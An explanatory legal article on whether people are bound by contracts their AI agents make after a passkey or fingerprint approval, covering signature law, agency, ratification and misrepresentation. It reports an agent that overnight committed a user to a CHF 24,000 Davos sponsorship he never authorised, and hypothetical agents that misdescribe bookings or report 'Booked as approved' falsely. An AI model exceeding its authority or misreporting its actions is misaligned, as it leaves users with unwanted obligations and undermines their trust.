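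The California defeats are easy to overstate. The *Fabian* court repeated that the burden of authenticating an electronic signature "is not great". On appeal, the companies had to show that their evidence was so strong that no judge could reasonably have rejected it, so another trial judge might have accepted some of the same evidence. Still, the National Law Review calls the inquiry "demanding and fact intensive", and companies have repeatedly lost because they failed to explain their own systems.

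California's courts also disagree about whether electronic signatures are easier to deny than handwritten ones. In *Iyere v. Wise Auto Group* (2023), the court reasoned that people can recognise their own handwriting but can't tell from a printed name whether they signed electronically. Watson's *California Court of Appeal Calls Into Question Evidentiary Value of Electronic Signatures* reports that an earlier decision had called this a "distinction without a legal difference". The *Iyere* reasoning fits passkeys well, because Maya couldn't recognise the signature her phone had made, which would look to her like a meaningless string of characters.

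### Three levels of signature in the European Union

The EU's eIDAS Regulation, in force since 2014 and amended in 2024, sorts electronic signatures into levels. The lowest is a simple signature, which is data that a person uses to sign and that is attached to or logically associated with other data. A typed name can qualify. Courts may not reject a simple signature merely because of its level or because it is electronic, but they can decide how much weight to give it as evidence.

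An advanced signature must meet four requirements. The table shows which ones an ordinary passkey meets and which ones a passkey meets when it signs a challenge computed from the text on the screen.

| Requirement | Ordinary passkey | Passkey with a challenge computed from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Uniquely linked to the signatory | Arguable, if nobody else can use it | Arguable, if nobody else can use it |
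| Capable of identifying the signatory | Only with the provider's registration records | Only with the provider's registration records |
| Made with a key that the signatory can, "with a high level of confidence", use under their sole control | Depends on copies and on who can unlock the device | Depends on copies and on who can unlock the device |
| Linked to the signed data so that later changes are detectable | No, because it doesn't cover the summary | Yes, for that text |

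An ordinary passkey approval is therefore a simple signature at best. One with a computed challenge could be an advanced signature if the provider had checked Maya's identity properly and only she could use the key.

Lawyers could argue either way about whether a passkey is under the user's sole control. A 1999 EU directive required a signature to be created using means that the signatory could keep under their sole control. The later wording, "with a high level of confidence", relaxed this requirement and allowed services to hold a signing key on the user's behalf. A passkey copied between Maya's own phone and laptop might well meet this requirement. If her partner's fingerprint also unlocks her phone, the argument for sole control is much weaker.

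A qualified signature is an advanced signature that is backed by a certificate from a supervised trust service provider and created with a certified device. It has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature throughout the EU. A normal passkey has neither the certificate nor the certified device, but it can serve as the login for a service that creates qualified signatures, where it unlocks a separate signing key. The 2024 amendment requires member states to offer digital identity wallets that let people make qualified signatures free of charge for private purposes.

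The level of signature can change who has to prove what. In Germany, a declaration with a valid qualified signature is treated as authentic unless the person who denies it presents facts that raise serious doubts. For a simple or advanced signature, the judge weighs the evidence freely. German law also requires a qualified signature when an electronic document replaces one that must be in writing, but hotel bookings don't have to be in writing. The regulation automatically treats qualified signatures as equivalent to handwritten ones, but not advanced signatures, so in a dispute like Maya's an advanced signature is mainly useful as better evidence.

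For consumers, the words on the button may matter more than the level of the signature. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a trader's order button must make clear that pressing it creates an obligation to pay. If it doesn't, the order does not bind the consumer.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a hotel in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022). A guest had reserved rooms in Germany through Booking.com by clicking "Buchung abschließen" ("complete booking") but didn't turn up, and the hotel demanded a cancellation fee. The court held that only the words on the button count, even if the rest of the page makes the cost obvious. It left the German court to decide whether people necessarily associate "booking" in everyday German with an obligation to pay.

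A fingerprint prompt labelled "Approve" could face the same objection. It is less clear how the rule applies if Maya presses the provider's button and her agent presses the hotel's, because she never sees the hotel's button, even if it is labelled correctly.

### Intention to authenticate in English law

English courts ask whether a person intended to authenticate the document. The Electronic Communications Act 2000 makes electronic signatures admissible as evidence, and in 2019 the Law Commission, which reviews English law, concluded that they can be used to validly execute documents if the signer has this intention.

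English courts have accepted both an automatic email footer and a click as signatures. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), a solicitor's automatic email footer was a signature because somebody had deliberately set it up and the solicitor knew that it would appear. In *Mehta v J Pereira Fernandes* (2006), however, an email address that the system had added automatically to a message was not a signature. In *Bassano v Toft* (2014), the High Court held that a borrower had signed a loan agreement by clicking "I Accept".

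A fingerprint under a clear order should easily meet this test, which is whether the person intended to sign. A treatise from the University of London Press also lists a cautionary function for signatures, which is to make the signer pause. A fingerprint probably does this badly, because people use the same gesture dozens of times a day to unlock their phones. That doesn't make the signature invalid, because a person can intend to sign without thinking very hard.

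English law can hold people to documents they signed without reading. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print. The court held her to it because she had signed and nobody had deceived her about its contents. Modern consumer law has softened this rule by letting courts refuse to enforce unfair terms. The hotel could still use the rule to argue that Maya signed the full booking conditions, and she could respond that she signed only a one-line summary.

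Under English procedure, someone who receives a document from the other side during a lawsuit is generally treated as admitting that it is authentic unless she gives notice that she wants it proved at trial. If Maya wants to dispute the provider's log, she has to give this notice in time.

### What Maya can plausibly deny

If the provider's records are in order, the user can't plausibly deny that someone approved the booking on her phone. She could deny that she was the one who approved it, but she would need a reason, such as a partner whose fingerprint also unlocks the phone. In California, a sworn statement that she doesn't remember might force the other side to prove its case. Good passkey evidence with a competent witness should be enough to do that.

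If the screen named a hotel and a price and asked her to confirm payment, she also can't credibly claim that she was only logging in. That claim is stronger if the button read "Continue" or the fingerprint prompt appeared with no explanation.

She can accept that the signature is hers but deny that she agreed to the €1,480 charge. Her denial is much weaker if she also confirmed the higher amount in her browser's payment window.

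Her strongest argument is that she never agreed to a non-refundable room. The only description she read called the room refundable, and an unread link is weak evidence of consent in an American court. But if she sues the hotel for a refund, she will usually need to show that the hotel promised one, and the false description came from her own agent.

The engineer can't plausibly deny approving a deletion, but can deny approving the deletion of live data. As with Maya's payment window, the second denial is harder to believe if the screen also showed the full command.

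## How much of the agent's conduct does one approval cover?

An approval normally covers the action described to the user, plus the routine steps needed to carry it out. When Maya approves "Hotel Aurora, refundable, €480", the agent may send the hotel her name and dates even though the summary didn't mention them, but it may not add a spa package. A standing mandate covers more, because it lets the agent choose what to buy.

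If the agent goes further than the user allowed, a contract it makes may still bind the user, depending on how a court links the agent's act to the user. A court can treat the agent as a tool, so that every message it sends is the user's own. Or it can borrow the rules for human agents, which bind the principal (the person an agent acts for) only if the agent had authority or appeared to have it, or if the principal approved the act afterwards. Statutes and the closest decided cases mostly support treating the agent as a tool. The rules for human agents apply only by analogy, but they are better suited to software that chooses its own steps.

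### The agent as a tool

UETA, the American model law on electronic transactions, calls software like Maya's agent an "electronic agent," meaning a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages, wholly or partly without a person's review. Despite the name, UETA's drafters regarded it as a tool and wrote that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They had in mind the rigid programs of 1999, but they thought AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and they expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

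Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, 15 USC 7001(h), a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

Under these provisions, a machine can make a contract, but they don't settle whether a particular booking binds Maya. E-SIGN leaves attribution to other law, and section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to other law. Maya's approval doesn't take the booking outside section 14, because the section applies even if only one side's acts go unreviewed, and hotel systems usually accept bookings automatically.

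The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American case law, takes the view that a program cannot be an agent in law and is instead an instrument of the person who uses it. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user's legal position is the same as if any other equipment had failed.

European courts have reached similar results with machines that businesses run. In the English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning treated a car park's ticket machine as making the owner's offer. In 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a traveller had typed "still unknown" into an airline's booking system in place of a second passenger's name. The court held that the company using the system, not the computer, makes and receives the declarations. It also held that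 their meaning depends on how a human recipient could fairly understand them, even if the software would process them differently.

If a court applied the German reasoning to Maya, it would treat the order as her own declaration and interpret it as someone at the hotel could fairly understand it. The hotel never saw her conversation with the agent, so the court would treat an order for a non-refundable room as exactly that, whatever she had told the agent.

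The tool view is convenient for merchants, who can't inspect a customer's instructions to the agent. It also puts the risk on the person who chose to use the agent. But it barely distinguishes small errors from large ones. If the agent had booked a whole floor of the hotel, the order would still be Maya's, and she would have to rely on the rules on mistake or misrepresentation to get out of it.

### Authority by analogy

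Agency law has a more precise way of dealing with an agent that exceeds its instructions. The Restatement's main concepts, which have close counterparts in English law, are these:

- **Actual authority** exists if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants the act done.
- **Apparent authority** exists if the other party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.
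- **Ratification** is approval after the event. It gives the act the same effect as if the principal had authorised it from the start.

Because software has no beliefs that a court could examine, a court using the analogy would probably ask what a sensible human assistant would have understood from Maya's approval. The assistant would have understood that she wanted a refundable room for €480, so the agent had no actual authority to book a non-refundable one.

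Apparent authority depends on what reaches the hotel. An agent can't create it by announcing that it has full powers, because the belief has to come from Maya's own conduct. A mandate that she signed and the hotel received would be strong evidence. If it allowed any room under €500, the hotel could rely on the agent up to that price and would have a warning above it. A wish that she expressed only in the chat would not limit what the hotel could assume. (American courts also use apparent authority in disputes over borrowed credit cards, where a federal statute complicates it.)

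The three kinds of approval would then work as follows.

| | Single approval | Batch approval | Standing mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Hotel Aurora, refundable, €480" | One tap for a train, a hotel and a dinner | "Any refundable room under €500" |
| Actual authority | That booking and the steps needed to make it | Every item on the list | Any booking that a sensible assistant would think fits |
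| Apparent authority | What the user's conduct leads the hotel to believe about this booking | The same, separately for each merchant | Bookings within the limits that the hotel has seen |
| Ratification | Accepting the booking after learning how it differs | Usually separate for each contract | Accepting a booking known to be outside the limits |

Batch approvals are risky because authority depends on what a person communicates, even if they haven't read everything they approve. An engineer who approves 40 listed commands with one tap authorises all of them, including those behind a "show more" button. The approval does not cover a command that was not on the list. If the screen showed two commands and "38 similar ones", the approval would cover only commands that were similar to the two shown.

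With a standing mandate, the user bears much of the risk of unclear wording. Suppose a user asks for concert seats "close to the main stage" and the agent buys tickets in row 20. The agent had actual authority if a sensible assistant could have read the instruction that way, even if the user had row 5 in mind. Past behaviour also matters. If Maya has accepted three non-refundable bookings without complaint, an assistant could reasonably conclude that she doesn't mind them. She can cancel the mandate at any time, but a hotel that has seen it and hasn't heard of the cancellation may still be able to rely on it.

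The mandate's technical limits are only part of the evidence. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether someone had validly granted it. For example, an agent might have the password to a company's payment system because an employee with no authority to spend its money had entered it.

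The company that supplies the software can be an agent in law, although the software itself can't. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California let an employment claim proceed on the theory that a supplier of AI screening for job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. A user who made the same argument about a shopping agent would have to show that the provider had agreed to act for the user and under the user's control. Many providers will presumably deny this in their terms.

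### Silence, and keeping what the agent bought

Maya might lose a good objection through what she does after the booking. A person can ratify an act by expressly accepting it or by behaving in a way that reasonably suggests acceptance. Under the Restatement, however, ratification normally doesn't bind someone who didn't know the material facts. Maya had said she might have to cancel, so whether she could is surely a material fact.

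Suppose the hotel emails a confirmation that includes the word "non-refundable".

If Maya never opens the email, her silence is weak evidence of ratification. The hotel could argue that she had reason to open it, since a court may infer knowledge from facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. That argument would be stronger if the subject line read "Your non-refundable booking" than if "non-refundable" appeared on the third page of an attachment.

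If she reads the email and does nothing for a month, her silence is stronger evidence of consent, because a reasonable person who objected would probably have said so while the hotel still had time to resell the room.

If she reads it and then stays at the hotel, she has almost certainly ratified the booking. She must accept or reject the booking as a whole, so she can't keep the room and drop the cancellation terms. Saying "I don't agree to this" at the reception desk would probably not help her if she then took the key. The position is different if she learns about the terms only after her stay, because she used the room without knowing the facts. She may still have to pay for the stay, since she got something of value.

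With AI agents, the user often learns what happened from the same software that made the mistake. If the agent reports "Booked as approved" and Maya replies "Great, thanks", she has accepted only the booking she thinks she has. The hotel can't convincingly reply that the agent had the true terms and that the law often treats an agent's knowledge as the principal's. An agent that exceeds its authority always has access to the facts about what it did, so the knowledge requirement would protect nobody if the agent's knowledge counted as the user's.

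Strictly, ratification concerns an act that someone else did on a person's behalf. A court that treated the software as a mere tool would not need the doctrine, but could reach much the same result by finding that Maya accepted the hotel's terms through her conduct.

### The Davos sponsorship

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) summarises the clearest reported example of an agent exceeding its instructions, from a New York Times story of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least to hold some meetings there. Overnight, the agent approached people involved with the event, bargained with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to keep him out. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

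No court decided whether the sponsorship agreement was binding. On the tool view, the agent's acceptance counted as Heyneman's own, so he had a serious problem.

Agency law gives him a better argument. He had authorised the agent to approach people and negotiate access, but he had not mentioned a sponsorship or a budget. The other side could reply that paying is one way to get a place on a stage and that he had left the method to the agent. Yao describes the human as controlling the "what" and the agent the "how", and accepts that the usual language of authorisation can support either side. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the two shared or the agent chose it without consulting him.

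Actual authority would be hard to find on those facts. A human assistant told to arrange some meetings would not normally commit an employer to $31,000 without asking. Apparent authority would depend on what the businessman had seen. If Heyneman had let the agent write from his own email account, the businessman could argue that Heyneman had presented the agent as his representative. But the size of the commitment and the overnight negotiation might have given the businessman reason to check.

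Heyneman doesn't seem to have ratified the sponsorship deal. When he learned of it, he said he couldn't pay, and he later paid a much smaller sum for attending. That payment looks more like a compromise than acceptance of the deal.

Asking Heyneman for approval first could have prevented the dispute or weakened his position. If the agent had displayed "Agree to pay CHF 24,000 for a corporate sponsorship?", he would presumably have refused. Had he approved, he could no longer have argued that the agent lacked authority. Approving a vaguer prompt, such as "Confirm participation in Davos?", would have left him most of that argument. He didn't need to approve every email. If the agent had been required to ask before promising any money, it could have worked through the night and left only the sponsorship payment for him to decide.

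### When the merchant refuses the agent

A user can approve an agent's actions, but the merchant may still refuse to deal with the agent. The March 2026 injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity* at first seemed to show that the merchant's refusal overrides the user's permission.

The Ninth Circuit vacated that injunction on 4 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking, and on a similar Californian statute. The court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under either, because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place on 10 September.

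The court's reasoning resembles the tool view. In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the court says the agent takes screenshots in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. The agent "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies partly on the user's direction. An agent that ran on the provider's own computers under a standing mandate might be a harder case. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the holding is tied to the facts presented. The case has also gone back to the trial court, so the ruling is not a final judgment.

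The decision concerns who "accesses" a computer, not whose contract it is, and it doesn't create a right to shop by agent. Amazon doesn't have to accept an order, and a hotel can still decline a booking or try to block automated visitors, however clearly Maya approved the purchase. The decision could also create a problem for users. If the user is the one who accesses the site, a merchant that forbids agents may direct its complaint at the customer.

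The law firm Freshfields has suggested that some merchants might block automated tools or require the user's explicit consent because the validity of automated contracts could be challenged.

### Rules written for automated contracts

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is a compromise between the tool view and agency law. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it.

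The model law then makes an exception for unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party can't rely on an action if both of these are true:

1. The person to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the person did not expect it.

Heyneman would have a fair chance under this test. He could argue that he had no reason to expect a sponsorship, and that a businessman negotiating with software at night should have suspected this. Maya would probably fail on the second condition. Many guests choose non-refundable rooms, and the hotel could not tell from an ordinary order that she was not one of them. The result for the €1,480 charge would be different if the hotel had received a mandate with a lower limit.

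The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model legislation, published model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. The rules start from the same principle of attributing the assistant's acts to the consumer who uses it. They also preserve ordinary consumer rights and require the assistant's supplier, among other duties, to let consumers adjust its settings and switch it off.

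The European Union may soon make some duties of this kind binding. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules for digital markets. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 26 of the proposal, which covers businesses that offer consumers software that can conclude contracts for them. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet certain criteria, such as a price above a set limit, or none. The consumer could change this choice at any time.

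The supplier would also have to record the choice in a durable form, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The record would help in a dispute over whether Maya had asked to approve each booking, but it would not show what a particular summary contained.

If the consumer has chosen to confirm purchases, the agent must show her key information before she commits, including the price and the merchant's identity. This would help Maya only if the cancellation terms also counted as key information. Legal 500 adds that using an agent would not waive any consumer rights, even if the consumer had chosen not to confirm purchases at all.

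Some purchases would need confirmation whatever the consumer had chosen. If a hotel paid the provider for proposing its rooms, the agent would have to disclose this and ask Maya before booking, even under a standing mandate. The same would apply to any other conflict of interest between the provider and the hotel. An agent whose provider is funded by subscriptions could therefore act alone more often than one whose provider is funded by commissions.

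Breaking these rules would automatically be an unfair commercial practice, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). But the duties fall on the agent's supplier, so a breach would not necessarily release Maya from her contract with an innocent hotel. The proposal also needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, and would apply only 12 months after entering into force. Under the timetable that Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) give in *Digitalregeln*, it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

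## Is the person bound if the summary was wrong?

The person is usually bound if the merchant had nothing to do with the error. Maya can get out of the booking if the hotel caused it to be wrongly described as "refundable", or knew or should have known that the description had misled her. If the error came only from her agent, the hotel can normally hold her to the contract, and any claim she has is against the agent provider.

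These are rules about contracts. They don't help the engineer, because approving a deletion made no contract with the client.

If the hotel has an order for a non-refundable room and can attribute it to Maya, either through her signature or through her agent's acts, she needs a legal reason to undo the order.

### Signing without reading

English law starts from *L'Estrange v F Graucob Limited*, a case about a café owner who signed for a cigarette machine. Lord Justice Scrutton said it is "wholly immaterial" whether a signer has read the document. American lawyers call the same idea the duty to read, although it doesn't require anyone to read a contract. It means that a person who signs one unread takes the risk of what it contains.

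The rule protects the other party, who can see a signature but not what the signer read or understood. That reason applies at least as strongly to orders placed by an AI agent.

Scrutton included an exception for fraud and misrepresentation in the rule. How much the exception helps the person depends on what the false statement was about and who made it.

### Deception about what the document is

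Under section 163 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law, some false statements prevent a contract from existing. The statement must concern "the character or essential terms" of the deal, and the person who seemed to agree must have neither known the truth nor had a reasonable opportunity to learn it. LibreTexts' *Misrepresentation* calls this fraud in the execution. In a typical case, someone reads and approves one contract, but the other side substitutes a different one before they sign.

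Section 163 doesn't expressly require the false statement to come from the other party. This makes it useful to Maya, because her own agent made the false statement. The price is surely an essential term, so she has a reasonable argument that she never agreed to €1,480. It is more doubtful whether a refund right is essential.

Her main difficulty is showing that she had no "reasonable opportunity" to know the terms. If the approval screen linked to the hotel's conditions, or the browser's payment window showed the true price, she had one. If the agent showed her a single line and no way to reach the hotel's page, she may not have. The hotel would reply that she chose a tool that didn't show her the page. Her argument is untested, and a court might well decide that section 163 was never meant to cover people who let a tool read the terms for them.

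English law has a narrower defence called *non est factum* ("it is not my deed"). It goes back to *Thoroughgood's Case* (1584) and at first protected people who couldn't read and had signed a deed that someone had misread to them. An agent that misdescribes a checkout does much the same thing, but Maya, unlike the people the defence first protected, can read.

In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), the House of Lords made it hard for most signers to escape a document by saying they had misunderstood it. Mrs Gallie signed a document without her glasses, believing it gave her house to her nephew. It transferred the house to his friend Lee, who mortgaged it to a building society and fell behind on the repayments. The Lords held that, for the defence to succeed, the transaction must be essentially different in substance or in kind from the one the signer intended, and that hers was not.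 They also limited the defence to a narrow class of people, such as those who are blind or illiterate or who, through no fault of their own, can't understand the document without an explanation. Lord Reid thought that an adult of full capacity generally could not use the defence just because they had relied on someone they trusted. *Norwich and Peterborough Building Society v Stead* (1993) adds that the signer must prove the essential difference and must also have acted carefully in the circumstances.

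Maya would lose, because a hotel room at a worse price or without a refund is still a hotel room. If the agent had described a weekend booking and the document was a timeshare contract, the difference in kind might be large enough for the defence to succeed, though she would still have to explain why she hadn't looked at the document. A blind user whose agent reads out the checkout is much closer to the people for whom courts created the defence.

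This category matters to lawyers because it affects innocent outsiders. According to a second summary of *Saunders v Anglia Building Society*, the deal between Mrs Gallie and Lee was voidable for misrepresentation, meaning she could cancel it but it was valid until she did. The building society had lent money in the meantime, and her only plea against the society was *non est factum*. If the transfer had been void, meaning it never took effect, Lee would have had nothing to mortgage.

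### Deception about the terms

Most false summaries concern the terms of a deal the person did mean to make. Section 164 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Defenses* reprints with its official comments, makes such a contract voidable if four things are true:

1. Someone made a false statement of fact.
2. The statement was either fraudulent or material.
3. It induced the other person to agree.
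4. That person was justified in relying on it.

A statement can be a misrepresentation even if nobody lied. In one of the Restatement's examples, a letter gives a generator's output as 2,100 kilowatts instead of 1,200 because of a typist's error. The letter is a misrepresentation even though its sender never noticed the mistake. A half-truth can also be a misrepresentation, as "free cancellation" would be if the right to cancel ended an hour after booking.

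An innocent error matters only if it is material, which normally means it would be likely to sway a reasonable person. Wrongly saying "refundable" easily qualifies. An error about a minor detail can qualify too if the speaker knows that this customer cares about it. The Restatement gives the example of a seller who is honestly wrong about the stable where a racehorse was bred. That error isn't material unless the seller knows that the buyer would like to own a horse from that stable. If Maya's agent had told the hotel that she might have to cancel, the hotel would have had similar knowledge about her.

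The false statement must have contributed substantially to her decision to book, but it need not be her main reason. Her original instruction is good evidence that it did contribute. Her reliance is usually justified unless the point is peripheral or no one would take the statement seriously. The other side may cite a notice under the chat window that the AI can make mistakes. That seems a weak argument when the same software prompts her to confirm a booking based on its own summary.

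If she succeeds, she can cancel the booking and recover her money. She generally doesn't have to prove that the error harmed her. Under a North Carolina decision in the Caselaw Access Project, a victim of fraud may instead keep the contract and sue for damages. She can lose the right to cancel by ratifying the booking after she learns the truth.

The 1951 English judgment in *Curtis v. Chemical Cleaning and Dyeing Co*, reproduced by Trans-Lex, offers a different remedy. Mrs Curtis took a white satin wedding dress to a cleaner's, where an assistant asked her to sign a "receipt". When she asked why, the assistant said, in effect, that the shop wouldn't accept liability for certain risks, such as damage to the beads and sequins. The paper actually excluded liability for any damage. The dress came back stained, and the Court of Appeal upheld an award of £32 10s.

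The cleaners could not rely on the clause, even though the assistant had made an honest mistake. Lord Justice Denning said that any words or conduct would be enough to prevent this if they misled the customer about the existence or extent of an exemption. Even handing over a document as though it were an ordinary receipt might be enough. He would have let the cleaners rely on the clause for damage to beads and sequins, because Mrs Curtis had agreed to that.

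Maya would like the same result, because she could keep the booking and drop only the no-refund term. But a court would have to extend the reasoning in *Curtis*, because the clause in that case excused a business from liability for its own negligence, which isn't quite what a no-refund term does. A more basic obstacle is that the assistant in *Curtis* worked for the cleaners, while Maya's agent doesn't work for the hotel.

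### When the user's own agent got it wrong

Section 164 has a separate rule for false statements by someone outside the contract. The misled person can still cancel the contract, unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the statement, and either gave value or relied materially on the contract.

That exception will protect most merchants. A promise counts as value, so the hotel gives value when it promises Maya a room. An automated system may do that within a second of receiving the order. If she spots the error a minute later, she is too late to cancel under this rule. In the Restatement's example, a stranger lies to a landowner to make him sell to a buyer who doesn't know about the lie. Once the buyer has promised to pay, the landowner can't cancel.

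In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case about automated trading, the Singapore Court of Appeal described almost exactly Maya's position. B tells A a falsehood that causes A to accept C's offer, and C neither knows of the falsehood nor takes part in it. The court could not see how the falsehood would undo the contract between A and C.

Maya's position is even weaker if the AI agent is treated as a tool, because the false line then looks more like her own misunderstanding, as if she had misread her notes, than a stranger's misrepresentation. Her contract with an innocent hotel stands either way.

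The rule can seem harsh, since Maya only believed the summary on her phone, but the hotel did nothing wrong either. If guests could cancel by showing that their own agent's summary was wrong, merchants would have to check what each customer had been shown before they could rely on an order.

Williston's classic American treatise on contracts lists exceptions to the merchant's protection in a section called *Misrepresentations By Third Persons*. In these cases the misled person can cancel, and several of them could easily arise with AI agents.

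The most important ground for cancelling is that the hotel caused the false statement. Suppose its data feed wrongly marked the room as refundable and the agent repeated this. The Restatement has a close parallel, in which a borrower gives false figures to a credit-rating company, which summarises them for its subscribers. A subscriber who relies on the summary and lends to the borrower can cancel the loan, because the error was the borrower's even though it came through someone else's summary. A hotel that supplies wrong data by accident has made an innocent misrepresentation, which is enough to let the person cancel if the point is material.

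A merchant also loses its protection if it knew or should have known of the false statement. In another old treatise, *Advantage Taken Of False Statement By Other Who Is Not Agent*, Page treats knowingly profiting from a stranger's lie as fraud. With a single booking, a hotel will rarely know of the false statement. But if 50 guests have complained that the same agent describes the same rate wrongly, the hotel will struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect an error in the next order. The same is true if it sold a non-refundable room after receiving a mandate that said "refundable only".

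The agent provider might also be the hotel's agent in law. Receiving a commission probably doesn't make it one unless it also agreed to act under the hotel's control. The argument is stronger if the provider advertises itself as the hotel's booking partner, since Williston includes people who merely purport to be agents. He adds that a principal who was innocent at first becomes a party to the fraud if he learns how he got his advantage and keeps it.

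Finally, the other party may have given nothing in return. If an agent shows the user "Donate €20" but pledges €200, the user can cancel the pledge unless the charity has already relied on it in a material way.

### Mistake

If misrepresentation fails, Maya can argue mistake. Courts are cautious about this argument because nearly everyone who regrets a contract can point to something they got wrong.

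Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* sets out the American conditions for avoiding a contract because of one party's mistake, from section 153 of the Restatement. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material effect that hurts the mistaken party, and that party must not bear the risk of the mistake. In addition, either the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or the mistake's effect must make enforcing the contract unconscionable.

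Stern and Greenwood give the example of a customer who needs to attend a conference in Paris, Texas, and whose agent books a trip to Paris, France. The first two conditions look easy to meet. The third is harder because people know that AI agents make errors, and a court could decide that anyone who uses one accepts that risk. Stern and Greenwood don't settle this, and they also ask whether a provider's disclaimer would be enough to put the risk on the customer. For the last condition, they imagine that the agent left the French hotel a note saying that the guest was coming for a conference in Texas. A receptionist who read it would have reason to know that something was wrong.

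English law is stricter. The mistake has to be about a term of the contract, and the other party has to know of it. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. In such a case, the seller can enforce the sale if he knows only that the buyer is wrong about the oats, but not if he knows that the buyer thinks the contract itself promises old oats. A court applied the same distinction in a 2008 shipping dispute, *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus*. One company settled a claim after getting a date wrong, and the other noticed but kept quiet. The settlement stood because the date was not one of its terms.

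Maya passes this part of the test because she was mistaken about the contract itself, which she thought gave her a right to cancel. A guest who wrongly believes that a hotel is quiet has only made a bad assumption. But Maya must also show that the hotel knew about her mistake. The hotel counts as knowing if it deliberately ignored the obvious, but not if it was only careless. If she proves that the hotel knew, the contract is void.

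A Singapore court can also set aside a contract if the other side didn't know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably. English authorities doubt that English courts have this power.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

A merchant's booking system may accept an absurd order without anyone at the company knowing. *Quoine v B2C2* is the leading decision on what the law then treats the merchant as having known.

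Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched outside prices. This left few orders on the exchange. On 19 April, its system wrongly flagged two customers who had traded with borrowed money as short of funds, and began to sell their bitcoin at the best price available. Almost all the remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The going rate had been about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers paid roughly 250 times that rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

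B2C2 won by four judges to one. The majority held that the customers had made no mistake about a term, because both programs had run as programmed. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but that was not a term of their contracts with B2C2.

The majority then asked what B2C2 had known. The trading programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, so the judges looked at the programmer's state of mind. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. They considered his knowledge from the programming until the programs made the contract, so a trader who learns of an error and leaves the software running cannot later plead ignorance. B2C2's programmer had added the fallback price mainly to protect the firm if the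 market dried up. He emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown" the next morning, after the contracts had been made.

Lord Mance dissented. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but he would have used the court's more flexible power to do justice and let Quoine cancel the trades. He reasoned that any human trader who saw them would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 did know as soon as someone looked, and nobody had yet relied on the trades in a way that prevented their reversal.

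Suppose Maya's agent bargains with a hotel's booking system, confuses cents with euros and offers €48,000 for a €480 room. The system accepts because its programmer told it to take any offer above the list price. The majority would ask whether the programmer had foreseen such mistakes and set out to profit from them. If he had never thought about them, the hotel could still have a strong argument for charging €48,000. Lord Mance would ask what the receptionist thought on seeing the booking in the morning. His approach seems much fairer here, though it makes automated contracts less certain.

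Similarly, if only the French hotel's software received the note about the conference in Texas, nobody at the hotel actually knew about the mistake. An American court could still find that the hotel had reason to know, because the information was in its own system.

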